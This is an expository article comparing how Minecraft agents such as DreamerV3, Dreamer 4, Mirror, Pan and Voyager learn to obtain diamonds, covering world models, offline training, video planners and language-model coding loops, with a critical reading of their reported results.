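The objection is that the help may still have been necessary. In a Hacker News discussion of the result (suddenlybananas, 2025, *DeepMind program finds diamonds in Minecraft without being taught*), one commenter argued that rewarding every step towards a diamond amounts to teaching the agent how to get one. Elsewhere in the discussion, Hafner corrected someone who thought the agent had learned from a video, and wrote that with only one point for each of 12 items, the agent has a lot to discover by itself.

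Both views are partly right. The agent has to learn a lot for itself. For example, it earns a point only for its first iron ingot, so it has to discover that an iron pickaxe takes three. It also has to learn to navigate unfamiliar terrain. But the reward list identifies the few items worth having. Without it, the agent would first have to find a diamond by chance.

The controls contain similar hints. The game has 379 recipes, and DreamerV3's 25 actions cover only a handful of them, chosen for the diamond task, so an agent that tries crafting commands at random chooses from a short list of useful items. The agent can also see which points it has already earned from the record of its highest item counts, so it does not need to remember them.

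Hafner and colleagues concede that, with the native interface, breaking blocks at normal speed is "impossible to discover from scratch without priors of how humans use computers". As an alternative, they suggest letting the agent learn how many times to repeat each action. The designers would then supply a general bias towards repetition, but the agent would still not need recordings of people.

Human beginners may need a hint here too. Several people in the Hacker News discussion recalled clicking repeatedly on a tree when they first played. One looked up the answer online, and another gave up after ten minutes.

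DreamerV3's networks learn from scratch, but the phrase is misleading for the whole system because people supplied a list of milestones and a simplified interface. The experiment shows that these can replace recorded human play.

Other researchers praised the result when the Nature paper appeared in April 2025. Jeff Clune, who had worked on VPT, told Scientific American that it was without question "a major step forward for the field". The Harvard computer scientist Keyon Vafa stressed that a single algorithm had learned many different tasks, which he called a notoriously hard problem. Vafa's point rests on results from more than 150 tasks and does not depend on how much help the agent had in Minecraft.

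### Replication and later agents

Hafner and colleagues released their code and their version of the Minecraft task, but there is still little independent confirmation of the diamond result. In *TransDreamerV3*, Dongare, Kharel and colleagues (2025) replaced the network that maintains the world model's memory with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their agent outperformed DreamerV3 in Crafter. They could not compare the two agents in Minecraft because they lost the connection to the game and then had trouble with the evaluation code. These technical problems give no reason to doubt the original result.

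Most later agents have returned to using human knowledge. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) uses the same 12 milestones for an agent that also receives hints from a language model. Mirror, which relies on a model trained on human video, has overtaken DreamerV3 at 10 million steps, the amount of practice at which the two can be compared. DreamerV3 made an iron pickaxe in 1.7% of episodes at that point. Ryu and colleagues report 15.6% for Mirror on the native interface and without rewards, in longer episodes that continued after death. Mirror kept a large lead when they applied DreamerV3's episode rules. They took DreamerV3's figure from the published results, so their comparison is not a replication either.

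Hafner and colleagues recommend their simplified controls to researchers who want an easy set-up, and VPT's controls to those who have human data. When Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap switched to mouse and keyboard controls for Dreamer 4, they trained the agent on recordings of people playing.

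## Can an agent learn the task from recordings alone?

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes without playing Minecraft during training, whereas VPT and DreamerV3 both needed practice in the game. Hafner and colleagues trained the agent *offline*, meaning on a fixed set of recordings, because they wanted a method that might also suit robots, which can do damage if a half-trained policy controls them.

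The recordings are 2,541 hours of play by Baker and colleagues' contractors. They include video, the players' actions, and a log of events such as mining a block or crafting a pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues used this log to work out when a player had done something worth a reward.

### Three phases of training

In the first phase, Dreamer 4 learns a world model. One network compresses each frame of video into a code, and a second predicts the next code from the earlier ones and the player's actions. Together they have two billion parameters. The second network's input covers up to 9.6 seconds of play.

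In the second phase, the network learns to act. Hafner and colleagues used the event log to find stretches of play in which someone completed one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. They gave the network the task as an extra input and trained it to minimise

−Σₙ log p(aₜ₊ₙ | hₜ) − Σₙ log p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ), for n = 0 to 8.

Here hₜ is the network's summary of the task and the play so far, a is the player's action, and r is the reward for completing the task. The first sum is behavioural cloning, extended to cover the next eight actions as well as the current one. The second trains the network to predict rewards, so it can later supply them without the game.

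Hafner and colleagues took two steps to keep the world model from predicting success too often. They trained its predictions on randomly chosen clips, and used the clips of completed tasks only for cloning and rewards. They also kept the task input from influencing its predictions, because otherwise asking for a diamond could make diamonds more likely to appear in the imagined game.

The third phase is imagination training with a critic, as in DreamerV3, except that the imagined play starts from moments in the human recordings instead of the agent's own past play. Training adjusts the policy π to minimise

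½ mean₋ log π(a | s) − ½ mean₊ log π(a | s) + 0.3 mean KL(π ‖ π_clone),

where s is the imagined situation and π_clone is a frozen copy of the policy from the second phase. Mean₊ is the average over steps that turned out at least as well as the critic predicted, and mean₋ is the average over steps that turned out worse. Actions in the first group become more likely and actions in the second less likely. Unlike cloning, this gives the agent practice in situations that its own mistakes lead to.

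Dreamer 4's KL penalty runs in the opposite direction to VPT's. It becomes large when the agent adopts an action that the clone almost never chose, whereas VPT's becomes very large when the agent almost entirely stops taking an action that the clone often chose. If training raised an action's probability from 0.1% to 50%, Dreamer 4's penalty would be 2.8 before weighting, while VPT's would be 0.7. Hafner and colleagues chose this direction to keep the policy within reasonable behaviour. It makes sense for offline learning, because the world model was trained on few examples of what happens after rare actions, and the agent cannot try them in the real game.

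### Is the imagined game good enough?

The world model generates each frame by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. With 64 steps per frame, an early version produced only 0.8 frames a second on one graphics processor. Using four steps raised the speed to 9.1 frames a second but made the video much worse. Its distance from real video, on a standard measure, rose from 306 to 875.

*Shortcut forcing* recovers most of this quality. The network learns to take one step that ends where two steps of half the size would. Repeating this training with larger and larger steps lets the network use four steps instead of 64, and it brought the distance down to 329. Small errors can still build up, because the model uses each generated frame to produce the next. Hafner and colleagues reduced this problem by training the network to predict the clean frame directly and by giving more weight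 to frames with little noise. With further changes to the network's design, the distance fell to 57 and the speed rose to 21 frames a second, slightly faster than Minecraft runs.

To test the world model's accuracy, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with five in Oasis, the best earlier model. The main weakness for the diamond task was the inventory, where items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. The reward predictions seem to have stayed accurate despite this, since Hafner and colleagues report on Dreamer 4's web page that the network accurately identified success in imagined scenes.

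### What each ingredient adds

Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer 4 with versions that lacked some of its components. Among the main diamond results, this comparison is the closest to a controlled experiment, because the agents learn from the same recordings, use the native interface and take the same 60-minute test. One of them starts from Gemma 3, a *vision-language model* (a network pretrained on images and text). The table gives success rates over 1,000 episodes and the average time taken in successful ones.

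| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond | Minutes to a stone pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from scratch, without tasks | 8.8% | 0% | 0% | 23.5 |
| Cloning from the world model, without tasks | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 15.7 |
| Cloning from scratch, with tasks | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% | 15.8 |
| Cloning from Gemma 3, with tasks | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% | 14.5 |
| Cloning from the world model, with tasks | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% | 8.9 |
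| Dreamer 4: the same, plus imagination training | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% | 6.7 |

Adding a task input to the clone trained from scratch raised its success rate for stone pickaxes from 8.8% to 53.8%. Without this input, a clone has to infer from the last few seconds what a player would be trying to do. But the input also gives the clone a human plan, because a program supplies the tasks in a useful order during the test. The comparison measures both effects together, and running the same agent with only the diamond task from the start would help to separate them.

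Starting from the world model helped too, with or without tasks. For iron pickaxes, neither did much alone, but together they raised the success rate to 16.9%. This could happen without any special interaction between them, because making an iron pickaxe takes a long chain of steps, and improvements to different steps can multiply. The figures for iron ingots fit this explanation. The simplest clone made an ingot in 0.2% of episodes. The world model alone multiplied that rate by about six and tasks alone by about 21, which predicts roughly 26% for the two together. The actual rate was 27.8%, though the 0.2% is based on only two successes.

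The world model was also a better starting point than Gemma 3, although Gemma 3's pretraining used far more data and computing power. Learning to predict what happens in Minecraft was evidently more useful for these tasks than learning from general images and text. However, some of the advantage may come from extra video, because the world model learned from all 2,541 hours of play, while the other clones used only the stretches relevant to the tasks.

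The effect of imagination training is the easiest to isolate, because Dreamer 4 and the clone in the row above it have the same world model, recordings and prompts. Imagination training changes only the small part of the network that picks actions. The success rate for logs stayed at about 99%, but the rate for iron pickaxes rose from 16.9% to 29.0%. The agent improved most at the later steps, where the clone failed most often.

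Dreamer 4 also became faster, taking an average of 13.3 minutes to make an iron pickaxe, compared with 17.0 for the clone. Cloning reproduces the pace of human players, including their detours, while reinforcement learning favours speed because it discounts delayed rewards. Dreamer 4's discount setting of 0.997 cuts the value of a reward by about 6% for each second of delay. These averages cover only successful episodes, so the two agents' times come from different sets of worlds.

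Only the full Dreamer 4 agent found diamonds, in seven of its 1,000 episodes. If imagination training made no difference, the chance that all seven successes would be Dreamer 4's rather than the clone's would be one in 128. That is fairly good evidence that the training helped with diamonds, but the evidence for iron pickaxes is much stronger, because the difference there is more than 100 episodes.

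### The last step

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in only about one in 40 of the episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe. After reinforcement learning, VPT did so in about one in four, even though its episodes lasted only ten minutes. Dreamer 4 usually had plenty of time left. When it did find a diamond, it took 20.7 minutes on average, close to the usual estimate for people.

Dreamer 4's short memory could make it hard to search a cave, but it does not explain the gap with VPT, whose memory was even shorter. A more likely reason is that VPT practised in the real game for about 1.3 million episodes and could learn from every diamond it found, while Dreamer 4 had to rely on recordings that show little diamond mining. When Ryu and colleagues divided 2,212 hours of the contractors' play into steps, they found 153 hours of footage for cobblestone and only 9.5 for diamonds. Offline agents can still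 do better than Dreamer 4's 0.7%, since a version of Ryu and colleagues' agent Mirror has reached 5.5%.

### Who keeps track of the diamond?

During a test, Dreamer 4 follows a fixed list of 25 prompts. The list starts with prompts for 10 logs, 20 planks and a crafting table, and ends with a prompt to mine diamonds. At the first tree, the agent's only task is to mine logs, and nothing in its input indicates that the logs are for a pickaxe or that the pickaxe is for mining diamonds.

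The list also lets Dreamer 4 avoid some problems that other agents had to solve themselves. VPT learned to return to crafting tables it had placed earlier. Dreamer 4's list includes a new table at three stages, so the agent does not need to find an old one. The prompts still leave some steps to the agent. For example, none of them includes placing the furnace or finding fuel, so the agent has to do both when prompted to make iron ingots.

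It is less clear what happens after a setback. Ryu and colleagues point out that Hafner and colleagues do not explain how the program decides that a prompt is complete, and Dreamer 4's code is not public. When the agent dies, it drops everything it is carrying, but the episode continues. If the list of prompts only moves forward, an agent killed while looking for diamonds would come back without a pickaxe and still be prompted to mine a diamond. It would have to make another pickaxe without being prompted, which would be a strong sign of goal-directed behaviour. The published success rates do not show whether this ever happened.

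### Did it use 100 times less data than VPT?

Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4 outperformed VPT's offline agent with 100 times less data, but the correct ratio is about 28. They compared their roughly 2,500 hours with the 270,000 hours of online video that Baker and colleagues found in their search. Baker and colleagues filtered that video and trained VPT on about 70,000 hours.

Even the corrected ratio compares different kinds of data. VPT's video came free from the web and did not record the players' actions, whereas all of Dreamer 4's recordings include the actions. At the contractors' rate of $20 an hour, 2,541 hours of play would cost about $50,000. Training also took a lot of computing power despite using less data. Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips.

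The comparison also leaves out VPT's best clone. Hafner and colleagues tested the foundation model and the version fine-tuned on early-game videos, and neither made a wooden pickaxe. Baker and colleagues had fine-tuned a third version on house-building recordings, and it made both wooden and stone tools.

VPT may also have played worse in the newer tests than in the original ones. Baker and colleagues reported that the foundation model averaged 0.19 crafting tables an hour, but in Hafner and colleagues' tests, it made at least one in only 1.7% of hour-long episodes. For both figures to be right, either the model made about 11 tables in each successful episode, or the model or test conditions differed. Dreamer 4 is still the better offline agent, because no VPT clone came close to its 29% success rate for iron pickaxes, but the size of its lead over VPT is uncertain.

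### How many recorded actions does it need?

A world model can learn a lot from video alone, such as what caves look like and how animals move, but it needs recorded actions to learn what each key and mouse movement does. Hafner and colleagues tested how many recorded actions are needed by training world models on all 2,541 hours of video while withholding the actions for most of it. They then gave each model 16 seconds of unseen play and the player's next actions, and compared the 16 frames it generated with the real ones.

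One measure was based on errors in individual pixels and the other on the structure of the picture. Having every action improved the results, and the table shows how much of that improvement each model achieved.

| Hours of video with actions | Pixel measure | Structure measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

A hundred hours is under 4% of the recordings. Baker and colleagues found that contractor play beyond about that amount did not further improve VPT's clones. In both cases, learning what the controls do took far less data than learning how people play.

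The model could also apply what it learned about the controls to worlds where it had seen video but no actions. Minecraft has two other worlds, the lava-filled Nether and the End, which has yellow ground and black towers. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video of all three worlds but gave it actions only for the ordinary one. In the other two, it still achieved 76% of the possible improvement on the pixel measure and 80% on the structure measure. A model that had never seen the Nether generated poor pictures of it, so the video was still necessary.

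These experiments tested predictions covering less than a second and did not involve an agent looking for diamonds. Dreamer 4 also needs recorded actions in its second phase, when it learns to imitate players, and event logs to learn which moments earn a reward. A hundred hours of labels may therefore be enough to train a good simulator of Minecraft but not an agent that can find a diamond.

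## Can video supply the plan while trial and error supplies the actions?

Dreamer 4 learned to act from recordings that include every keypress. Mirror, an agent Ryu and colleagues at MIT released in October 2026, uses video of people playing only to learn what to do next. It learns which keys to press by practising in the game.

### Splitting the policy in two

Mirror has a *video planner*, which generates video of the next moments of play, and an *action network*, which infers the keys and mouse movements that would produce them. The action network does the same job as VPT's inverse dynamics model, which was trained on contractors' recorded keypresses.

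Suppose an agent with history h and task l takes action a and then sees the frame o′. There are two ways to break down the probability of this:

Mirror: p(o′, a | h, l) = p(o′ | h, l) × p(a | h, o′)

Dreamer 4: p(o′, a | h, l) = π(a | h, l) × p(o′ | h, a)

Both of Dreamer 4's factors involve actions, so learning them requires recordings that include actions. Mirror's first factor involves no actions, so it can be learned from video alone. Its second factor leaves out the task, so the action network can learn it from any play, even clumsy play. Leaving out the task is safe only if the agent's action can be identified from the frames. A click on empty air, for example, changes nothing on the screen. Ryu and colleagues expect that a small amount of recorded action data would resolve such cases.

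The planner started as Cosmos3-Nano, a general video model from NVIDIA with 14 billion parameters. Ryu and colleagues trained it further on 2,946 hours of video from Baker and colleagues' contractors. The planner keeps the last 12 seconds of play in memory and predicts the next 1.6 seconds. The Minecraft footage came from paid players, so the experiments do not yet show that the method works with unsorted gameplay videos from the web.

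### The practice loop

1. The planner looks at the recent frames and imagines what comes next, such as the view turning towards a tree.
2. The action network guesses the action that would produce this. During exploration, the program adds random noise to the guess.
3. The agent carries out the action, and the game produces the real next frame.
4. The program stores the action with the real frames before and after it.
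5. Training adjusts the action network to minimise −log p(a | h, o′), where o′ is the real next frame, even if the planner imagined something else.

Step 5 makes every attempt a valid training example. If the plan shows the view turning right and the agent jumps instead, the attempt still accurately records what jumping looks like. As the action network improves, the agent follows the plan further and gets practice at its later parts.

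Ryu and colleagues describe the action network as trained from scratch. In the diamond experiments, however, its image-processing layers came from V-JEPA 2.1, a pretrained vision model, and only the layers that output actions started from random weights. Before training began, the network could therefore interpret images but had not learned what any key does.

Ryu and colleagues tested whether the planner's guidance matters by pairing the same planner with different action networks and giving each pair ten short tasks, such as "chop down the tree". The player started with iron tools and had 30 seconds for each task.

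| How the action network learned | All ten tasks | Chopping a tree | Entering a cave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 42% | 0% | 90% |
| Practice guided by the planner | 64% | 100% | 50% |
| Recorded human actions | 71% | 80% | 60% |

Random play was enough to learn walking and swimming. Guided practice helped most with chopping trees and digging, where the agent has to keep attacking the same block. Guided practice did worse than random play at entering caves and placing blocks. With only ten attempts per task, some of these differences may be luck.

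### Why the agent stays at a step until it succeeds

Suppose the agent faces a tree and has not learned how to break a block. The planner predicts frames of the block cracking, but the action network outputs the wrong action and the block stays whole. Because the planner always starts from the real frames, it predicts the cracking again. The agent remains at the tree until noise produces the right action. The action network then learns from that success and can repeat it in later episodes.

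Learning one step at a time saves an enormous number of attempts. Suppose a task has ten steps and an untrained agent has a one in 100 chance of getting each one right. If it has to get all ten right in a row by luck, it needs about 10²⁰ attempts. If it can stay at each step until it succeeds, and then remembers how, it needs about 100 tries per step, or 1,000 in total. Minecraft is harder than this example, because a wrong action can drop a pickaxe or lead the agent into lava.

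Noise also prevents the action network from losing actions altogether, by keeping every action at some minimum probability. The network trains on its own choices, and the frames don't show whether it clicked on empty air. If it happens to click less often for a while, it trains on fewer clicks and then clicks even less, until it may stop clicking altogether. Ryu and colleagues made the noise change slowly because players usually hold a key for many steps. Too much noise slows the agent down, so in the diamond experiments they used it mainly when the agent seemed stuck.

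The planner does not always keep proposing the same step. After repeated failures it often gave up on the current goal and imagined the next one, even though the agent had not finished. Ryu and colleagues countered this with *guidance*. The planner makes one prediction with a caption describing the goal (c) and one without (u), and combines them as

u + w(c − u).

At w = 1, the result is the ordinary prediction for that goal. Ryu and colleagues set w to 7, which exaggerates the caption's effect. When the agent gets hurt, the program temporarily lowers w to 0.01, so the planner falls back on what players usually do when hurt, such as fight or flee. Much of the agent's persistence therefore depends on a hand-chosen setting.

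The planner can also change its approach after a failure. In one test, the agent had to escape from a lake of lava and returned to the start each time it died. It escaped only 3% of the time when the program erased the planner's memory after each death. When the program kept the memory, the agent escaped more often and favoured certain directions. Keeping the memory did not help a VPT clone as much.

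### Five hours of practice on the BASALT tasks

For the four BASALT tasks, Ryu and colleagues trained the planner further on videos of people doing each task, then trained the action network by trial and error for five hours, or 360,000 steps.

| Task | Mirror, from its own practice | Mirror, with recorded actions | Best other learned agent | GoUp, partly hand-written | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
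| Find a cave | 82% | 91% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| Make and photograph a waterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Pen up animals | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| Build a village house | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Each agent played only 11 worlds, and Mirror's lead at finding caves was only two worlds. The waterfalls are stronger evidence, because Mirror made four while eight other learned agents made none. GoUp's script could pour the water but froze when the agent was submerged, whereas Mirror swam out.

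The scoring was also simpler than in the original competition, where human judges compared videos. A waterfall counted if the agent placed the water and had it in view at the end, whether or not it was beautiful. Mirror ended an episode when the planner generated a grey screen. Ryu and colleagues had put grey screens in the training videos wherever a player pressed Escape to finish.

### An iron pickaxe without rewards

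The diamond task is too long for the planner to handle alone, so Ryu and colleagues wrote a program that divides it into 16 steps. The program gives the planner, but not the action network, a caption for the current step, such as "Current subgoal: stone pickaxe". To choose the step, it reads the agent's inventory and works backwards through the recipes from the diamond to find the first thing still missing. If the agent dies and loses everything, the planner gets the caption for logs again.

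They ran the agent in three settings, which test different things.

| | Self-play | Perfect planner | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the plan | Video planner | VPT's trained agent, playing ahead in a copy of the game | Video planner |
| How the action network learned | 140 hours of its own play | About 80 hours of its own play | About 3,000 hours of recorded human play |
| Diamonds | None | Some | 5.5% of episodes |

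In the self-play setting, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 20 of 128 hour-long episodes, or 15.6%. Under DreamerV3's episode rules, Mirror's rate was 8.6%, about five times DreamerV3's rate after the same amount of practice. DreamerV3 was ahead at only one milestone, cobblestone, with 67% compared to Mirror's 57%.

Mirror used no rewards, but people still supplied its list of steps. In DreamerV3, such a list determines which actions training strengthens, while in Mirror it only changes what the planner generates. Ryu and colleagues also used the contractors' event logs to find clips of each step for the planner, and the action logs to draw in the mouse cursor, which is missing from menus in the videos. They expect better captioning models to make the event logs unnecessary.

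Ryu and colleagues also ended a training episode early if the agent missed a deadline for an item such as a crafting table, and they started some episodes from a saved world in which it already had a stone pickaxe. These rules could favour successful play, as a reward does. The researchers argue that the rules had little effect of this kind, because at least 92% of the milestones the agent reached came within the deadlines.

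### What the planner has to know

The second setting tests whether the planner or the action network limited Mirror's performance. VPT's agent, already trained with reinforcement learning, played ahead from Mirror's current position in a copy of the game, and Mirror received the resulting frames as its plan. The action network learned to follow these frames well enough to get diamonds, without ever receiving VPT's actions.

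This is good evidence that practice can teach the necessary controls and that the video planner was the main obstacle. Getting diamonds this way still depends on rewards, because VPT's agent had learned from them. Ryu and colleagues write that Mirror needed an order of magnitude less practice than DreamerV3. That is true when Mirror's 80 hours are compared with DreamerV3's full 1,400 hours of training, but DreamerV3's earliest diamond came after about 420 hours, roughly five times Mirror's total.

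The video planner performed worst when the agent made mistakes that people rarely make. It had only a few hours of footage for each later step, so it had few examples of how to recover. In simpler games and robot simulations, the planner learned from expert programs. Their play was less varied than people's, so Ryu and colleagues had to add examples of recovery using a version of DAgger.

Mirror therefore needs human play to show what should happen on the screen and how fast, but not which keys were pressed. This can be an advantage, as it was in two Atari games where the expert, a program trained by reinforcement learning, often pressed the fire button when it could not shoot. Those presses did not change the frames, so Mirror did not copy them, and it beat the expert's score by 10% in one game and 25% in the other.

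### Diamonds with recorded actions

The offline version of Mirror, which learned the keys from recordings as Dreamer 4 did, found diamonds nearly eight times as often. Mirror succeeded in 7 of 128 episodes and Dreamer 4 in 7 of 1,000. With so few successes, Mirror's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Even 2% is well above Dreamer 4's observed 0.7%, so Mirror's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

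Ryu and colleagues credit Mirror's lead over Dreamer 4 to learning the plan from video and learning the actions separately, but their comparison does not isolate this factor. Mirror's planner is several times larger than Dreamer 4's world model and was first pretrained on general video. Mirror also updates its captions based on the inventory, while Dreamer 4 works through a fixed list of prompts. Running Dreamer 4 with Mirror's captioning program would show how much of the gap comes from better prompts.

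### Pan: goals given as pictures

Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes another way to learn what to do from video without recorded actions. The robotics company's model, Pan, has four billion parameters and receives its goal as a picture, such as one of a longer cobblestone wall or a house with a wooden floor. Alex, a company founder, said Pan was trained on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video.

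Videos do not come with goals, so training uses a later frame of each video as the goal for the frames before it, a method called *hindsight relabelling*. If a player sets out to find sheep but ends up in a village, the recording is still a good example of how to reach a village. Mirror's action network uses the same idea on a much shorter scale when it learns from a jump that should have been a turn.

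The model uses these examples to learn a *value function*, V(s, g), which is roughly the probability that someone in situation s will later reach the goal frame g. It also learns which frame is likely to come next for a player with that goal. It can learn both without knowing which keys the player pressed. An agent with a good value function can choose the action whose immediate result has the highest value, so it does not have to work out a long plan at every step.

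Pan still has to learn which action produces which result. Pantograph taught it this with a smaller dataset that includes actions. Ryu and colleagues give the dataset's size as 2,000 hours of expert play. Pan therefore learns from human play what Mirror learns by practice.

According to Pantograph, Pan can fight monsters, search for particular objects, cross difficult obstacle courses and build structures, including in kinds of environment it never saw in training. Alex contrasts this with Dreamer, which needs a hand-written reward and new training for each task. But Alex also calls Pan "a lot less consistent" than the scripted characters in ordinary games.

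Pan's value function could also help it improve on the players it learned from. Mirror's planner predicts what a skilled player would probably do next, so it will treat a common but slow method as a good plan. A value function can instead favour a rarer move that makes reaching the goal more likely. For similar reasons, Pantograph hopes that reinforcement learning on video will eventually produce superhuman agents, though an agent can find such moves only if the value function scores them correctly.

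## What did the language model contribute in Voyager?

Mirror and Pan learn what to do next from video of people playing. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe an agent, Voyager, that instead gets this knowledge from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which had learned about the game's recipes and creatures from its training text. They wrote a program that sends GPT-4 a request, runs the code it returns and includes the results in the next request, without training any network weights.

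The language model in Voyager writes code that calls Mineflayer, a scripting library that handles walking, mining and crafting and reads the state of the game directly. Voyager therefore tests the model's knowledge of what to do in Minecraft and its ability to write that down as a program, but not perception or motor control.

### One task through the loop

Suppose Voyager holds four pieces of raw iron, one coal, seven planks, a furnace and a crafting table. It might make an iron pickaxe like this:

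1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt lists the inventory, the nearby blocks and creatures, and the tasks completed and failed so far. The prompt also gives a standing aim, to "discover as many diverse things as possible". "Craft 1 iron pickaxe" would be a sensible reply.
2. The program searches its library of code from earlier tasks and retrieves the five pieces whose descriptions fit best, such as one for smelting iron.
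3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program, and Voyager runs it. The first draft might put cobblestone in the furnace as fuel, a mistake GPT-4 tended to make.
4. The error message goes into the next prompt, and GPT-4 revises its program. The second draft might burn the coal and get the ingots, then stop because the pickaxe needs two sticks. A third draft makes sticks from the planks and crafts the pickaxe.
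5. After each draft, a separate request asks GPT-4 to judge from the inventory and other game data whether the task is done. If it isn't, GPT-4 suggests what to fix.
6. Once the check succeeds, the program stores the code and asks for a new task. After four failed drafts, it records a failure and asks for a new task anyway.

Later programs can call the stored ones, so a program for mining diamonds can start by calling the one that makes an iron pickaxe.

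GPT-4's knowledge of the game makes some discoveries trivial. *Lomekwi*, a 2026 paper on how language-model agents discover tools, gives the example of rotten flesh, which zombies drop. A new player has to kill a zombie to learn this, but GPT-4 starts with that information.

### What Mineflayer takes care of

In Voyager, a single command makes the agent find a block of the requested kind, walk to it, dig it out and collect it, so GPT-4 never has to produce 60 attack actions in a row. Another command smelts iron and waits for each ingot to finish.

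Wang and colleagues also removed some of the game's setbacks. When Voyager dies, it comes back with everything it was carrying, and it gets its crafting table and furnace back after each program.

Mineflayer also helps find ore. GPT-4's instructions limit block searches to 32 blocks and add "Do not cheat", but a search within that distance still finds ore behind solid rock. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, measured how much this helps. They gave language models two versions of the same tools. One version covered only blocks that the character had seen or touched, while the other covered every block in the part of the world that the game had loaded. Each model played 50 one-hour games with each version.

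| | Tools limited to what the character has seen or touched | Tools that see through rock |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond, three mid-sized models | 32–40% of runs | 76–94% |
| Separate stages with nothing hidden to find, one model | 148 of 150 attempts | 149 of 150 |
| Separate stages with a hidden target, one model | 41 of 150 | 125 of 150 |

The model could already craft and build almost perfectly, so the advantage of seeing through rock was in searching. Limiting this view to 32 blocks, as in Voyager, kept 98% of the advantage in the one model tested. Yi and colleagues argue that a score obtained with the unrestricted tools measures both the agent and whatever its tools can read. Their set-up lacks Voyager's task proposals and growing library, so these figures do not show how often Voyager would find a diamond without seeing through rock.

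### Against other ways of using GPT-4

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three earlier methods of prompting a language model, which they adapted to Minecraft. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds reflection on past mistakes, and AutoGPT breaks a goal into subgoals. All three had to collect as many kinds of item as possible. Each method had three runs of up to 160 rounds, writing or revising one program per round. The table gives the average number of different items collected, then the average number of rounds needed to get the first tool of each material.

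| Method | Items | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 63 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |
| AutoGPT | 19 | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Reflexion | 5 | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| ReAct | 3 | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Voyager made its first wooden tool 15 times as fast as AutoGPT, but AutoGPT's times are doubtful. The standard deviation reported for AutoGPT's iron tools is 103 rounds, which is impossible for three runs that average 135 and all end by round 160. Either some runs lasted longer or the standard deviation is wrong. The difference in items collected is better evidence, because Voyager's worst run collected 58 and AutoGPT's best collected 25.

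Voyager's only diamond tool was a sword, but nobody had asked it for a diamond, so this doesn't show that it was bad at getting them. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues emptied its inventory, put it in a new world and gave it one of four tasks: make a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword or a compass, or fill a bucket with lava. GPT-4 divided each task into subgoals. With its library from the earlier runs, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts within 50 rounds. The three diamond pickaxes took 19 rounds on average.

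Without its skill library, Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but needed about 50% more rounds. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in four with Voyager's library. The library was useful in new worlds and to another agent, but it mostly reduced the number of rounds Voyager needed.

The gap between AutoGPT and Voyager without its library is more informative, because both used GPT-4 to choose subgoals and write programs. A major difference was how they decided a subgoal was complete. AutoGPT moved on whenever a program ran without an error. If a program looked for iron, found none and ended normally, AutoGPT would start the next subgoal without any iron. Voyager would catch this by checking the inventory.

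### Which part mattered most?

Wang and colleagues also changed one part of Voyager at a time and counted how many kinds of item it collected.

| Change | Effect on the number of items |
|---|---|
| Random tasks instead of GPT-4's proposals | 93% fewer |
| GPT-3.5 writes the programs instead of GPT-4 | 82% fewer |
| No check on whether the task succeeded | 73% fewer |
| No skill library | Progress levels off in the later rounds |

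Choosing tasks at random hurt Voyager's performance most. The program drew the tasks from 101 items that Voyager had obtained before, so each was possible, but many came too early. An agent asked for a diamond sword before it has a pickaxe is likely to use up all four drafts without succeeding. Kanitscheider and colleagues' reinforcement learning agent had the same problem when it practised obtaining randomly chosen items.

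This ablation shows that Voyager needs a sensible order of tasks, but not that the order has to come from a language model. Mirror's program finds one by working backwards through the recipes. Wang and colleagues tried a hand-written list of ten tasks ending in a diamond, and it scored lower than GPT-4's proposals. But that list names only about a dozen items, so an agent following it had little chance of collecting as wide a variety.

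The result for GPT-3.5 is better evidence of what the language model contributed. GPT-4 still proposed the tasks and checked the results in that version, so the drop in performance came from worse programs. Hand-written code can partly make up for this weakness. Odyssey, a later agent, has a library of 223 skills written by its developers. Without this library, a small language model mostly failed to write exploration programs that ran, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026).

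### The case for the loop

Voyager keeps playing because its main loop has no end. Whenever a task succeeds or fails, the program prompts GPT-4 for another, so GPT-4 does not control whether play continues. GPT-4 also retains nothing between requests, so the program keeps a list of completed and failed tasks and includes it each time it requests a new task.

Voyager keeps exploring, but the loop also limits how long it pursues any one task. After four failed drafts it moves on, and it returns to the task only if GPT-4 proposes it again.

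If the loop matters this much, a better one should help even when the language model stays the same. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) tested this with two newer models. In its loop, the agent first works backwards from the goal through the skills it already has. When a program fails, the loop traces the fault to a stored skill and repairs it. The loop also changes reliable skills less often than unreliable ones.

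| Runs that made a diamond tool | Voyager's loop | Shi and colleagues' loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In total, Shi and colleagues' agent succeeded in all 12 runs and Voyager in three of 12, which is strong evidence that the loop can determine whether an agent completes a long task. Voyager's success rate with these models was no better than its one in three with GPT-4. Without the repair step, Shi and colleagues' agent made no diamond tool in three runs.

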